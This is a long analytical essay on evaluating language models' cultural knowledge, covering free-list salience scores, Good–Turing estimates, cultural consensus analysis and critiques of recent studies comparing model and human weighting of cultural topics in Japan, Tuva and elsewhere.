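| Buddhist name for the dead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |

Researchers use slightly different versions of the formula. Keddem and colleagues print it without the "+ 1", which gives the last item on every list a score of zero. In the standard version, people with longer lists have more influence, since a list of four adds 2.5 points and a list of two adds 1.5. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* rescaled each of 399 respondents' scores to add up to one, so that everyone counted equally.

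### Comparing a model's list with the insiders' list

Suppose a model answers the same question with five items: the family grave, incense, the household altar, belief in an afterlife and mourning dress. The list includes three of the insiders' seven items, or 43%. But those three are among the more salient, with a combined *S* of 1.30 out of a total of 2.10, so the list covers 62% of insider salience. (Rescaling the lists as in the Kiribati study would make this 60%.) Most of the shortfall comes from omitting condolence money. Adding it would raise coverage to 90%, while adding both inheritance and the Buddhist name would raise coverage by only five points.

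No insider named the afterlife or mourning dress, so 40% of the model's items are unsupported. Developers need this figure as well as coverage, because a model could reach full coverage by listing five thousand topics. But an unsupported item may still be a good one, since insiders in Osaka may not think to mention funeral dress if everyone there knows what to wear. Showing insiders the model's list at the end of the interview would help to identify such items.

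Five people are far too few for a real study. Coverage falls to 56% without the third respondent and rises to 72% without the fifth. In *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*, Major-Smith and Purzycki recommend measuring this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the respondents and recalculating *S*.

An average can also hide differences within a community. In *Examining Values, Virtues, and Tradition in the Republic of Tuva* (2020), Purzycki and Bendixen analysed free lists of what makes a good or a bad Tuvan, collected in interviews in Tuva, a Russian republic in southern Siberia. Kindness had the highest salience score of any good quality among women (0.39) but scored 0.14 among men, who put honesty first (0.32). A model's list that included kindness but left out honesty would fit the women better than the men. Developers can check for such differences by calculating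 coverage separately for each group.

Drinking was the most salient mark of a bad Tuvan (0.53). Schwartz's survey has no item about alcohol, and the nearest is probably "moderation", under tradition. A developer who started from Schwartz's ten value types could easily write a full set of questions for Tuva without asking about alcohol.

All these figures depend on how researchers sort the answers. Purzycki and Bendixen combined "drunk" and "too much alcohol" but kept drugs and smoking separate. In *Parental perspectives on children's social learning in four cultures*, researchers sorted parents' answers into 27 categories, and a second person who sorted a tenth of them agreed 85% of the time. Such agreement shows that the categories are clear, but not that the parents would have grouped the answers the same way.

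### Estimating what nobody has mentioned yet

A list can cover everything that five people said and still miss what a sixth would say. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next concern mentioned will be new, and he credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of concerns mentioned exactly once by the total number of mentions.

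The five people in Osaka made 16 mentions in total. Three items came up only once: inheritance, the Buddhist name and care of the widowed parent. The estimated chance that the next thing an insider mentions will be new is therefore 3/16, or about 19%. This works because, if we set aside one of the 16 mentions at random, there is a 3 in 16 chance that it is the only mention of its item and so would be new to someone who had heard the other 15.

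The estimate is only approximate here because it relies on mentions being independent, and they aren't, since nobody lists the same thing twice. It also depends on how answers are grouped. If a researcher grouped inheritance and condolence money together as "money", only two items would be named once among the 15 mentions, and the estimate would fall to 13% even though the answers were the same.

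Many researchers use a simpler rule and stop interviewing at "saturation", when new people add little. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, tested this rule on 28 sets of free lists from 1,147 interviews, on subjects ranging from fruit to scary things. They defined saturation as the point where each new person would add less than one new item. Reaching it took between 15 and 194 interviews, with a median of 75.

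When Weller and colleagues kept only the first three answers from each person, the median number of interviews needed to reach saturation fell to 16, even though the researchers had learned less. The Osaka lists show the same problem. Each person named an average of only 0.6 items that nobody else did, so this tiny study would arguably count as saturated.

Longer lists also included more of the salient items, meaning those named by at least four of the first 20 people. Ten full lists typically included 95% of these items, while ten lists of three answers each included 53%. A high percentage is expected for full lists, because an item named by exactly four of the 20 people has a 96% chance of appearing in a random ten of their lists. But the drop to 53% shows that an interviewer who stops at three answers, without asking "what else?", can miss many salient items.

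Larger samples matter most for concerns that few people would mention. If one person in five would mention a concern, 14 interviews give a 95% chance of hearing it at least once. If only one in 20 would, it takes 59 interviews to reach the same chance.

Researchers can also try to estimate the total number of items, using a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. If one person names 15 illnesses, another names 31 and five appear on both lists, the estimated total is 15 × 31 / 5 = 93. For the first two people in Osaka, the same formula gives 4 × 4 / 3, or about five, although the group named seven. The estimate is too low because people tend to give the same obvious answers. Correcting for this can raise the estimate a lot, as when Weller and colleagues' figure for kinds of fabric rose from 210 to 753. Developers should probably not rely on any estimate of the total.

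### When a model stops producing new items

A developer might apply the same tests to the model. Suppose they ask it for a list 500 times and get 2,500 mentions, with only five items mentioned just once. The Good–Turing estimate is 0.2%, so the list looks practically complete.

But the estimate applies only to the source of the mentions. It shows that this model, given this prompt, has almost nothing new to add, but it doesn't show what people in Osaka would say. If the model never mentions condolence money, that concern will still be missing after five hundred lists.

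Human samples have this limitation too, since interviews with 500 schoolteachers would mostly exhaust the concerns of schoolteachers. The mistake is easier to make with a model because sampling it again takes almost no effort. A model that always replies with ten bullet points may also seem to run out of ideas before it has, as would a person allowed only three answers.

Developers can get more concerns from a model by asking for longer lists, changing the prompt or using another language. These methods are worth trying before paying for interviews. But each new prompt has its own limit, and different models may share gaps if they learned from similar text. A better test is to plot how much insider salience the combined list covers as the number of samples grows. If the curve levels off at 62%, more sampling of the same kind won't cover the remaining 38%.

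### Do insiders share one set of answers?

A coverage score assumes that insiders share a list of concerns. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a test of whether people share one set of answers. In its model, an anthropologist asks several people the same questions without knowing which answers their culture considers correct. Each person gives the correct answer if they know it and guesses otherwise. Two people who both know a lot will therefore agree often, while two who are guessing will agree only by chance.

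Let *D<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that person *i* knows the answer to a question, and let *L* be the number of options. The chance that two people agree is

$$P(\text{match}) = D_iD_j + \frac{1 - D_iD_j}{L}$$

Researchers can solve for *D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub>* from how often each pair agrees. Separating each person's knowledge takes at least three people. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions Aiko and Botan agree 86% of the time, Aiko and Chie 72.5%, and Botan and Chie 70%. After correction for lucky matches, the three products are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Aiko's *D* squared is then 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, so her *D* is 0.9, which means she knows 90% of the answers. The same method shows that Botan knows 80% and Chie 50%. The model then calculates the most likely answer to each question, giving more weight to the responses of people who know more.

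Romney and colleagues tested the method by giving 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge to 41 students at the University of California, Irvine. They estimated each student's knowledge using only the students' agreement with each other, and these estimates correlated 0.93 with the real scores. The method recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. It failed on the other one because most students wrongly thought the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton.

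The model assumes that the same answers are correct for everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person's level of knowledge is the same across all the questions. If these assumptions hold, a single factor should explain most of the pattern of agreement, and everyone should score positively on it. Keddem and colleagues repeat a common rule of thumb that the first factor should be at least three times as large as the second.

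In data from a Guatemalan town, answers about contagion passed the test, but answers about "hot" and "cold" medicine failed it. Residents sorted 27 diseases by whether they were contagious, and then by whether they needed hot or cold medicine. For contagion, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%. All 24 people agreed that measles was contagious and that arthritis was not. For hot and cold medicine, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative scores on the first.

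Romney and colleagues checked whether there were two camps, each with its own system of hot and cold, by analysing the 12 people with positive scores separately. Those 12 did not agree with each other either. So the residents could all answer the question, but they had no shared set of answers.

A failed test can mean that the questions don't belong to one cultural domain, that people lack shared knowledge of it, or that something else went wrong. In each case, a developer shouldn't train a model to give "the Guatemalan view" of hot and cold medicine. The topic may still belong on the list, since people can disagree about things they care about. The developer could look for subgroups with their own consensus, or have the model present the range of answers.

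Passing the test doesn't show that a list is complete, because the test only covers answers to questions that someone thought to ask. The method also treats disagreement as ignorance, so a member of a minority with a coherent but different view would get a low *D*, and their answers would get little weight. Romney and colleagues warn that the method does not suit personal preferences, so it works better for "Would families here expect this?" than for "Do you want this?" It also doesn't suit repeated answers from one AI model, because their agreement is weak evidence, as with CAReDiO's simulated raters.

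### What spirits care about in Tuva

Tuvans traditionally believe that "spirit-masters", or *cher eezi*, watch over particular places and their natural resources. People leave food, money and prayer ties for them at ritual cairns. The anthropologist Benjamin Purzycki began by interviewing a few people about these spirits. One said that the spirits did not care about litter or how people behaved, as long as people "fed" them. That answer contributed to his first, tentative account of Tuvan belief.

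Free lists from a broader sample contradicted it. Purzycki and Bendixen acknowledge that the most salient answer to what angers the spirits was pollution and destruction of the natural environment. In *Appealing to the minds of gods* (2023), Bendixen, Apicella and colleagues later studied 72 Tuvans and also found that harm to nature was the most salient category of things that anger the spirits (0.69). Ritual was the most salient category of things that please them (0.57).

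The researchers in the later study used their own categories. They counted keeping sacred places clean as "ecology" and making offerings as "ritual", although a Tuvan who clears rubbish from a sacred spring might see no difference between the two. The interviewers also asked for no more than about five items, and Tuvans gave 2.2 on average. Weller and colleagues' results suggest that lists this short could easily miss salient concerns.

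Tuvans rarely listed theft, lying or other wrongs between people among the spirits' concerns. In *Tyvan cher eezi and the socioecological constraints of supernatural agents' minds* (2011), Purzycki concluded from free lists and a survey that the spirits were not concerned with morality. But the survey also suggested that Tuvans thought the spirits knew about moral behaviour nearby.

In *The minds of gods*, Purzycki (2013) had 88 Tuvans rate the spirits' knowledge of 50 matters, some moral and some not, as Jarrett (2013) describes in *Findings from the first study to compare the minds of gods*. They gave the moral matters higher ratings, including those who had listed no behaviour between people. In *The Moralization Bias of Gods' Minds*, Purzycki, Willard and colleagues asked directly how important it was to the spirits to punish wrongs such as theft, murder and deceit. In Tuva, 92% of the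 answers gave it at least some importance.

The free lists probably missed a real belief that few people think to mention. The direct questions may have suggested the idea, and "at least some importance" is a low threshold, but Tuvans also said that the spirits knew and cared less about moral acts committed further away. People who were agreeing with every suggestion would not have made that distinction. A model trained only on the lists might generate the claim that the spirits don't mind theft, and many Tuvans would disagree.

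People may also leave out things they don't want an outsider to know. A man in Osaka might talk freely about incense but not about the brother who stopped speaking to him over their father's will. Public disapproval can influence answers too. On the Fijian island of Yasawa, people listed faith and truth among the things that *anger* ancestor spirits. Bendixen and colleagues' explanation is that local Christian churches have succeeded in demonising the spirits. People who still honour their ancestors might have given a different list.

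No calculation can reveal a topic that everyone keeps quiet about. The Good–Turing estimate depends on rare mentions, and a topic that nobody mentions doesn't produce any. Researchers have to look for such topics in other ways, such as training community members as interviewers, asking what goes wrong in other people's families, or describing a funeral with something missing and seeing whether anyone objects.

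## Whether models give topics the weight that insiders give them

A list can cover every topic and still give some the wrong weight. To detect this, developers need to know how much weight insiders would give each topic. Google researchers have surveyed people in 13 countries about what matters in their culture and used some of the answers to evaluate three language models.

### What people in 13 countries called important

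In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) report an online survey of 5,629 people, conducted between September 2024 and January 2025. National samples ranged from 56 people in Cameroon to 533 in the United Arab Emirates. Respondents answered open questions about what the word "culture" meant to them and which "artifacts, practices or other attributes" of their own culture they considered most important. They also picked, from a list of 19 social identities, the three that mattered most when they thought about culture.

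In the closed question, 48% chose "religion or tradition", ahead of family (39%), nationality (36%) and ethnicity or tribe (34%). But the most common choice was ethnicity or tribe in Nigeria (70%), education in Italy (60%) and the area where people live in Japan (53%). Van Liemt and colleagues write that religion or tradition was in the top three everywhere, but in their figures it was fourth in South Korea, at 32%.

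The wording "religion or tradition" probably raised these numbers, since people can value tradition without calling themselves religious. In Japan, 43% chose that option, but when Pew asked a different question, only 6% said religion was very important to them.

The open answers were more concrete. South Koreans named Bulguksa Temple, Germans the Berlin Wall, Brazilians *feijoada* (a bean stew) and Nigerians the New Yam festival. Landmarks and architecture came up often, perhaps partly because "artifacts" came first in the question. When asked what "culture" meant to them, the same people mentioned social practices and customs most often. So even the insiders' own priorities depended on how the researchers asked.

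The people surveyed may also not represent their countries. The paper describes the sample as nationally representative, but its age table shows nobody over 34 in Nigeria and nobody over 54 in Japan, so either the samples are not representative or the table is wrong. The Indian survey was only in English, which excludes most Indians.

### What people never want AI to depict

The survey also asked whether any aspects of people's culture should never be represented in generative AI tools. A large minority in every country said yes, from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon, and the share was at least 30% in nine of the 13 countries. More people said yes than no in only four countries (Cameroon, Italy, Japan and the United Arab Emirates), and between 21% and 36% were not sure. These results show less agreement than the global consensus that Van Liemt and colleagues see behind such limits, which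 they call "redlines".

Religion and tradition were common themes everywhere. One Nigerian answered "prayers", and someone in Cameroon wrote "language, ancestral libations". Others wanted to keep AI away from painful history, such as slavery in the United States or massacres in Indonesia. A German respondent was so worried about fake images that they wanted no pictures of people.

Some of these people objected to any depiction, while others objected to bad ones. A Brazilian respondent, for instance, did not want samba or Carnival shown commercially and out of context. The researchers therefore suggest that models never generate the most sacred material, and generate other religious material only when they can do so very accurately.

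The redlines also affect how developers should use importance weights. Of the people who chose religion or tradition as important to their culture, 66% also rated it as sensitive for AI to depict, compared with 42% of those who chose the area where they live. If a model's answers contain little about prayer in Nigeria, they may leave out something important, but they may also match what some Nigerians want. A list of cultural questions should still cover prayer, including whether people want a model to write prayers for them.

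### From answers to weights

In *Cultural Authenticity*, van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) used the open answers about what matters most in nine of the countries: Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the answers using 11 facets of culture, such as cuisine, events and sports. A facet's weight in a country is its share of all the labels for that country. In Japan, the weights were 55.6% for architecture and physical spaces, 11.9% for customs, 4.7% for cuisine and zero for sports. Across the nine countries, architecture and physical spaces had the highest average weight, at 45%, followed by customs at 14%.

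The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku each describe every country 425 times, using 85 prompts five times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro also listed the facets that each description mentioned. A model's weight for a facet was that facet's share of all the facet mentions in the model's descriptions.

The prompts were variations on five requests from *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of how a model described 50 cities. That study found that only 21% of the model's descriptions of African cities dealt with culture, a lower share than for cities in Europe or the Americas. The model was also more likely to describe the economy of African cities than that of cities elsewhere. *Cultural Authenticity* examines whether models emphasise the right parts of a culture when they do describe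 it.

It has three main findings:

- All three models spread their attention much more evenly over the facets than people did.
- For GPT-4o and Claude, the match with people's weights was worse for countries that were culturally further from the United States. Gemini showed no clear trend.
- The models made nearly the same errors, with correlations of about 0.97 between them.

Gemini matched people best in six countries and GPT-4o in France, Italy and Mexico, while Claude consistently scored lowest. Van Liemt, Davani and colleagues conclude that models describe cultures as tourists would, emphasizing what is exotic and missing the priorities of the people who live there.

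That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the weights. People, not models, gave nearly half their weight to places such as temples, palaces and the Colosseum. A model that treated all 11 facets equally would give each 9.1%, which for values and beliefs is more than people gave in six of the nine countries. If the models do weight the facets almost equally, they emphasise landmarks too little and, in most of these countries, values and beliefs too much.

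### One label for people, several for models

The even spread may also be due in large part to how the study measured it. The study instructed Gemini to sort each human answer into the one category that best described the whole answer, but to list every facet mentioned in the models' descriptions.

The paper shows some survey answers with several labels, but the published weights fit the instruction to give each answer one label. Japan's percentages correspond to whole numbers of people (178 for architecture, 38 for customs and so on) that add up to 320, the number surveyed there. The same is true in the other eight countries.

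Suppose 100 people each name a temple, a festival and a dish, and Gemini picks the temple every time, so architecture has a weight of 100%. If Gemini instead listed everything they mentioned, architecture, events and cuisine would have a third each. The people's priorities are the same in both cases, but they look much more balanced in the second.

The models' descriptions were also long. In one description, a model could write ten paragraphs about shrines and one sentence about baseball, and each topic would count once. If every description mentioned all 11 facets, the model's profile would give them equal weight, whatever the model emphasised. Van Liemt, Davani and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss how much weight a description gives to each topic.

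Length alone can distinguish a model's answer from a person's answer to the same question. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 250 Americans took online surveys about drones and privacy. The answers that seemed to come from a language model were longer and more detailed than the rest.

*Cultural Authenticity* asked people and models different questions. People said what was most important to them, while many of the prompts asked the model for everything it knew about a country. Only one of the five original requests mentioned culture. The researchers say they chose realistic requests to see what users would get. This is a fair reason, since someone who asks for a description of Japan does receive the flat, encyclopaedic answer. But that answer doesn't show that the model lacks information about what people in Japan care about. Even people who think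 shrines matter far more than sport would mention sport if asked for everything they know about Japan.

### Religion under four headings

*Cultural Authenticity* presents its facets as coming from the survey answers, but the researchers adapted them from a taxonomy that Google had already published. According to *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) collected topics for the taxonomy from existing AI benchmarks, used a language model to suggest more, compared the result with academic literature and revised it among themselves. They call the list illustrative, not exhaustive. The survey respondents had no part in writing the taxonomy, so applying it to their answers comes close to an imposed etic.

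The taxonomy splits religion across four categories, with religious spaces under architecture, worship under rituals, religious holidays under events, and deities under beliefs. One Japanese respondent named shrines, temples, the Obon festival for the dead, visiting graves, the equinox observances and the first shrine visit of the new year. The paper shows this answer with the labels architecture, events, customs and values, but not "religious rituals", even though nearly everything the respondent named concerns ancestors or worship.

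Under the one-label rule, that answer would have counted only once, perhaps as architecture. This helps explain why religious rituals have a weight of 2.8% in Japan and 3.5% in Indonesia, although 43% of Japanese and 68% of Indonesians chose religion or tradition in the closed question. The closed question didn't offer buildings or food as options, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a developer who divided a hundred questions about Japan by these weights would write 56 about architecture and three about religious rituals, even though many of the people who named a shrine presumably cared more about what they do there than about the building.

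The researchers checked 258 of the labelled answers themselves and judged 97% of the labels accurate. They counted a label as wrong only if nothing in the answer matched it, so "architecture" counts as accurate for an answer about shrines and graves, even if the person who wrote it would have called it something else. The check could not detect missing labels, and they relied on Google Translate for languages they didn't know well. Asking some of the respondents to sort the answers would have been a better test.

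Gemini's judgement also calls for some caution. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found that the older Gemini 2.0 rated the accuracy and richness of models' answers about Nigeria's Igbo culture much more generously than native experts did. But sorting answers by topic is easier than grading them, and the choice of categories probably caused more problems here than Gemini's sorting did.

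### Why the models' errors look alike

The researchers subtracted the weight people gave each facet from the weight each model gave it, which produced 99 errors per model (11 facets in nine countries). The correlations between the models' errors were 0.971, 0.977 and 0.968, which seems like strong evidence that all models misunderstand culture in the same way. The researchers infer that the models inherited a common bias from similar training data, and that switching models would barely help.

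A calculation that is not in the paper shows that two models can disagree completely about Japan and still have errors that correlate at 0.97, as long as both spread their weight fairly evenly across facets. It uses two invented models, A and B, which both give architecture 9.1%. Every other facet gets 11.1% from one model and 7.1% from the other, with A higher on some facets and B higher on the rest.

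| Facet | People in Japan | Model A | A's error | Model B | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 55.6 | 9.1 | −46.5 | 9.1 | −46.5 |
| Customs | 11.9 | 7.1 | −4.8 | 11.1 | −0.8 |
| Communication | 6.6 | 7.1 | +0.5 | 11.1 | +4.5 |
| Values and beliefs | 6.3 | 7.1 | +0.8 | 11.1 | +4.8 |
| Cuisine | 4.7 | 11.1 | +6.4 | 7.1 | +2.4 |
| Events | 3.1 | 11.1 | +8.0 | 7.1 | +4.0 |
| Important figures | 3.1 | 7.1 | +4.0 | 11.1 | +8.0 |
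| Religious rituals | 2.8 | 7.1 | +4.3 | 11.1 | +8.3 |
| Performance and art | 2.2 | 11.1 | +8.9 | 7.1 | +4.9 |
| Fashion | 0.3 | 11.1 | +10.8 | 7.1 | +6.8 |
| Sports | 0.0 | 11.1 | +11.1 | 7.1 | +7.1 |

(The remaining 3.4% of Japanese answers fitted none of the facets.)

The two models' weights have a correlation of −1, but their errors have a correlation of 0.97 because both sets of errors include the same very large value for architecture, which comes from the survey.

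The same point holds more generally. Let *v* be people's weights and *d* a model's departures from a flat profile. If two models' departures are unrelated to each other and to *v*, and vary by the same amount, their errors correlate at about

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(v)}{\operatorname{Var}(v) + \operatorname{Var}(d)}$$

Japan's weights have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The formula gives 0.97 when the models' departures have a standard deviation of 2.7 points. A value of 0.97 is therefore possible even if one model gives cuisine 12%, another gives it 6%, and the models share no view of Japan.

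This calculation assumes that the real models weight topics almost equally. The paper says they do but shows their weights only in charts. If they do, the 0.97 mostly repeats the first finding, that models weight topics evenly, and adds little evidence of a common bias. To look for such a bias, the researchers could correlate the models' weights instead of their errors. A strong correlation would mean that the models give more weight to the same topics.

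Flatness also complicates the finding about distance from the United States. One of the study's measures of fit is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same proportions and 0 when they have no facet in common. A model that gave every facet the same weight in every country would score 0.71 for Brazil, where people's answers were relatively spread out, but only 0.50 for Japan, where they were concentrated on architecture. So the fit can differ between countries even if the model has equally little information about all of them. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini was compared with the same survey weights and showed no clear trend. But with only nine countries, the pattern is weak evidence that models are less accurate about distant cultures.

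### Tests of newer models

Newer models have since replaced all three models in *Cultural Authenticity*. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) tested six models, including two newer ones, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They counted how often people in 18 countries had asked about each of 16 topics on the website Yahoo! Answers. They then told the models to take the perspective of each country and rank the same topics by how curious people there were about them, which avoided the labelling problem.

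The models' rankings of topics barely matched people's. On a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order), GPT-5 averaged −0.22 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged −0.12. The small Llama-3-8B scored highest, at 0.17. Models ranked family and relationships high, as well as music and entertainment, while people asked more about arts and humanities, beauty and style, and business and finance.

Llama's match was no better for Western countries than for others. The match was among the best for Argentina, Brazil and France, but negative for Mexico and the United Kingdom. This is another reason to doubt that models' topic weights simply get worse with distance from the United States.

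However, what people ask strangers online is a poor guide to what they care about. The woman in Osaka doesn't need to ask anyone how to clean her parents' grave, and a person may ask about a tax form without caring about tax. The models may also have been right that family matters more to people than beauty and style. The study gives good evidence that models can't predict what people type into a question site, but much weaker evidence that models misjudge what matters to people.

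The strongest evidence on recent models concerns norms rather than topics. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares models' estimates with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in each of 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating on the same scale. People and models therefore responded to the same scenarios, and answer length could not affect the result.

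All four models made societies look too similar, estimating differences that were on average 43% to 49% as large as the real ones. They were also poor at identifying which societies would find a given behaviour more acceptable, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did much better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more about norms for behaviour like kissing and flirting. Within each society, the models spread their ratings more widely than people did, so they didn't make societies look similar just by avoiding extreme numbers.

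The errors were smaller in more developed societies. But those societies also had less unusual norms, and their ratings varied more from scenario to scenario. When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for both differences, most of the pattern disappeared. *Cultural Authenticity* did not adjust for them when it compared countries by their distance from the United States.

The survey samples were mostly students and not nationally representative, although their answers on belief in God and some other values followed those of representative surveys fairly closely. Prompting in the local language helped only modestly. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries in English or in Arabic.

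None of this shows how a current model would weight topics if it faced the same task as the survey respondents. Developers could test this cheaply by asking the model the survey's own question, limiting its answers to the length that people typically wrote, and having insiders sort both sets of answers without knowing which came from the model. They would apply one labelling rule to all the answers, preferably one that records every topic an answer mentions.

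The researchers would also need to know how much two groups of insiders differ by chance. If they randomly split the 320 Japanese respondents in half, the two halves' weights for architecture would often differ by five or six points, so a gap of that size between people and a model would be little evidence of a real difference. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* made a similar comparison for values and found that models playing members of a community were further from the whole community than random groups of its real members were.

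## Whether broad categories hide the situations where cultures differ

Even if a model's list gave each topic the same weight as insiders do, its questions could still cover the wrong situations. For example, people in Seoul and Singapore might both put a fifth of their questions under "family", but the Seoul questions might be about what a daughter-in-law owes her husband's parents at the holidays, and the Singapore questions about marriage between people of different religions. Comparing the two weights would not show this difference.

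Broad survey questions can hide differences in the same way. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) notes that it is unclear how to turn a World Values Survey rating of the importance of family into behaviour, and that answers from distinct cultures can fall into overlapping clusters.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* describes Re³Culture, a dataset that researchers at Microsoft and five universities released in October 2026. People in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore picked situations for it that they thought revealed their culture's values.

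### How participants chose situations

Re³Culture sorts its questions into 15 topics and 146 subtopics. "Family and kinship", for example, has 11 subtopics, including gender roles, respect for elders and loyalty between partners. In each round, a participant worked through these steps:

1. They chose a topic and a subtopic, and wrote three to five principles about how people in their culture should behave, most important first.
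2. They picked a question from a prepared pool and rated it from 1 to 5 on three points: whether it involves values that are important in their culture, whether their culture would answer it differently from others, and whether people really face such situations. If any rating was below 4, they had to pick another question.
3. They chose and ranked the values that should decide the case, wrote an answer, and listed responses to avoid. They did this as they thought their community would expect, and then again according to their own views.

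One participant in Singapore chose the question of whether a person should stay in the background and not seek the spotlight, and rated it 4 on all three points. When ranking for the community's view, this participant put modesty in public first and rewarding achievement second. Their personal ranking put rewarding achievement first and did not include modesty.

The paper's summary reports over 700 participants, while its tables list 924, all of whom completed value questionnaires. Far fewer wrote about situations. They wrote 6,402 answers to 4,219 different questions, and dividing the number of answers by the average per person gives about 504 people: 134 in China, 100 in Japan, 97 in South Korea and 173 in Singapore. Local firms recruited participants using evidence such as nationality, length of residence, language and family background. Participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar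 with language models, which probably kept out some older people.

### Questionnaires and concrete cases

The researchers checked whether people's answers to Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire predicted how they ranked values in a concrete case. GPT-5.4 first assigned each value a participant chose to one of Schwartz's ten types.

Suppose a man in Seoul has a questionnaire profile that puts self-direction above benevolence. When he considers whether someone should turn down a job abroad because their parents are ill, he ranks caring for dependants above making one's own life choices, the opposite of what his profile predicts. Across all such pairs of values, the questionnaire predicted the order correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other participants' questionnaires did worse the more they differed from the person's own, so a person's profile does help predict how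 they will rank values in a given case, but only slightly.

However, the test was hard. People chose fewer than three values per question on average, and the scoring compared only their top-ranked value with the others they chose. A questionnaire that correctly predicted which values someone would choose, but not which they would rank first, would get no credit.

Participants may also have ranked their values fairly loosely. A language model compared their written answers with their rankings and judged that 95.3% of the answers fitted the chosen values, but only 34.9% clearly followed the stated order. That share fell to 12.5% when the researchers swapped the top two values, so the answers did reflect the order to some extent. But if people's own answers often left the order unclear, no questionnaire could predict it very accurately.

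A more basic explanation is that each situation brings some values to mind and not others. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that the values active at the time best predict a person's choice. Almost anyone thinking about ill parents will think of the parents' welfare, even someone who rates independence highly in general.

A fairer test of a questionnaire would add up a person's choices across many situations. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave 47 adults in the United States a longer Schwartz questionnaire and then over a hundred dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Each dilemma had four possible actions, each expressing a different value. The values in people's questionnaire answers correlated at 0.41 with the values in their choices.

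This support is weaker than it looks, because the figure seems to compare the group's average questionnaire profile with its average choices, which gives only ten points, one per value. A correlation of 0.41 from ten points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. Language models also wrote the actions, so a value could be passed over only because the action representing it was unappealing. Still, neither study gives developers reason to think they can predict from a 21-item questionnaire what someone would do about a sick parent.

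### The same topics, different subtopics

The order of values also changed by topic. In questions about law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity 20.1% of the total weight across values and self-direction 15.3%. In questions about personal life choices, they gave conformity 11.5% and self-direction 36.1%.

These figures are averages over all four countries, so they show differences between topics, not between cultures. Some of the reversal also comes from the topics, since a question about someone's own life choices is already partly about self-direction. But the figures show why a single ranking of values for "Japanese culture" would mislead a model. If the model applied that ranking to both traffic laws and choosing a career, it would get at least one of them wrong.

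*Repertoires, Not Scores* goes further and argues that such shifts demonstrate cultural competence. In this view, people have a repertoire of responses and know which to use when, so a model whose values change with the situation may be doing well. But it is hard to distinguish such a model from one that changes its answer whenever someone rewords the question. The paper proposes dividing the change in a model's answers between truly different contexts by the change between trivial variations. If a model's support for an indirect request rises by 30 percentage points when the listener is a boss instead of a friend, and moves by 10 points when only the wording changes, the ratio is 3. A ratio near 1 would suggest that the model is merely unstable.

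Differences between the four communities were small at the level of broad topics. Family, education, work and personal life choices were among the most popular everywhere, while religion, the environment, and arts and traditions were less so. The researchers compared each country's share for a topic with the average of the four:

| Country | Topic | Difference from the average (percentage points) |
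|---|---|---|
| China | Family and kinship | +1.27 |
| China | Social interaction | +1.01 |
| Singapore | Religion and spirituality | +2.07 |
| Singapore | Politics and public affairs | +2.05 |

Looking only at the 15 topics would miss some differences between the communities, which chose different subtopics within some of them. For instance, arts and traditions had a similar share in all four countries, but the subtopic participants chose within it had a statistically significant association with their country.

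The study's rules may explain part of both results. Participants had to write at least 12 answers or work for three hours, and they had to choose a new subtopic each time. A woman in Beijing who cared most about obedience to parents could choose that subtopic only once and would have to write her other answers about something else. This rule pushes every community towards spreading its answers evenly across topics, so the real differences between topics could be larger than one or two points.

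However, the subtopic differences could be smaller than they look, because the four countries had different pools of questions. If Japan's pool contained ten good questions about festivals and South Korea's contained one, more people in Japan would choose festivals even if both groups cared about them equally. The researchers acknowledge that their chart of the largest subtopic differences does not adjust for this. They could adjust for it by dividing each subtopic's share of the choices by its share of the pool.

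### When people supply their own situations

An older study avoided the problem of the pool by having people supply the situations. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe typical situations in which a value matters. The study covered 23 of Schwartz's values, and each person wrote about four.

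The researchers expected countries to differ more in these concrete examples than in abstract ratings, where a person's country explains only 2% to 12% of the variation. They found fewer differences than they had hoped, with only two examples differing by at least 50 percentage points between any two countries. For protecting the environment, 62% of Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of Indians. For creativity, 57% of British participants mentioned art, compared with 6% of Indians.

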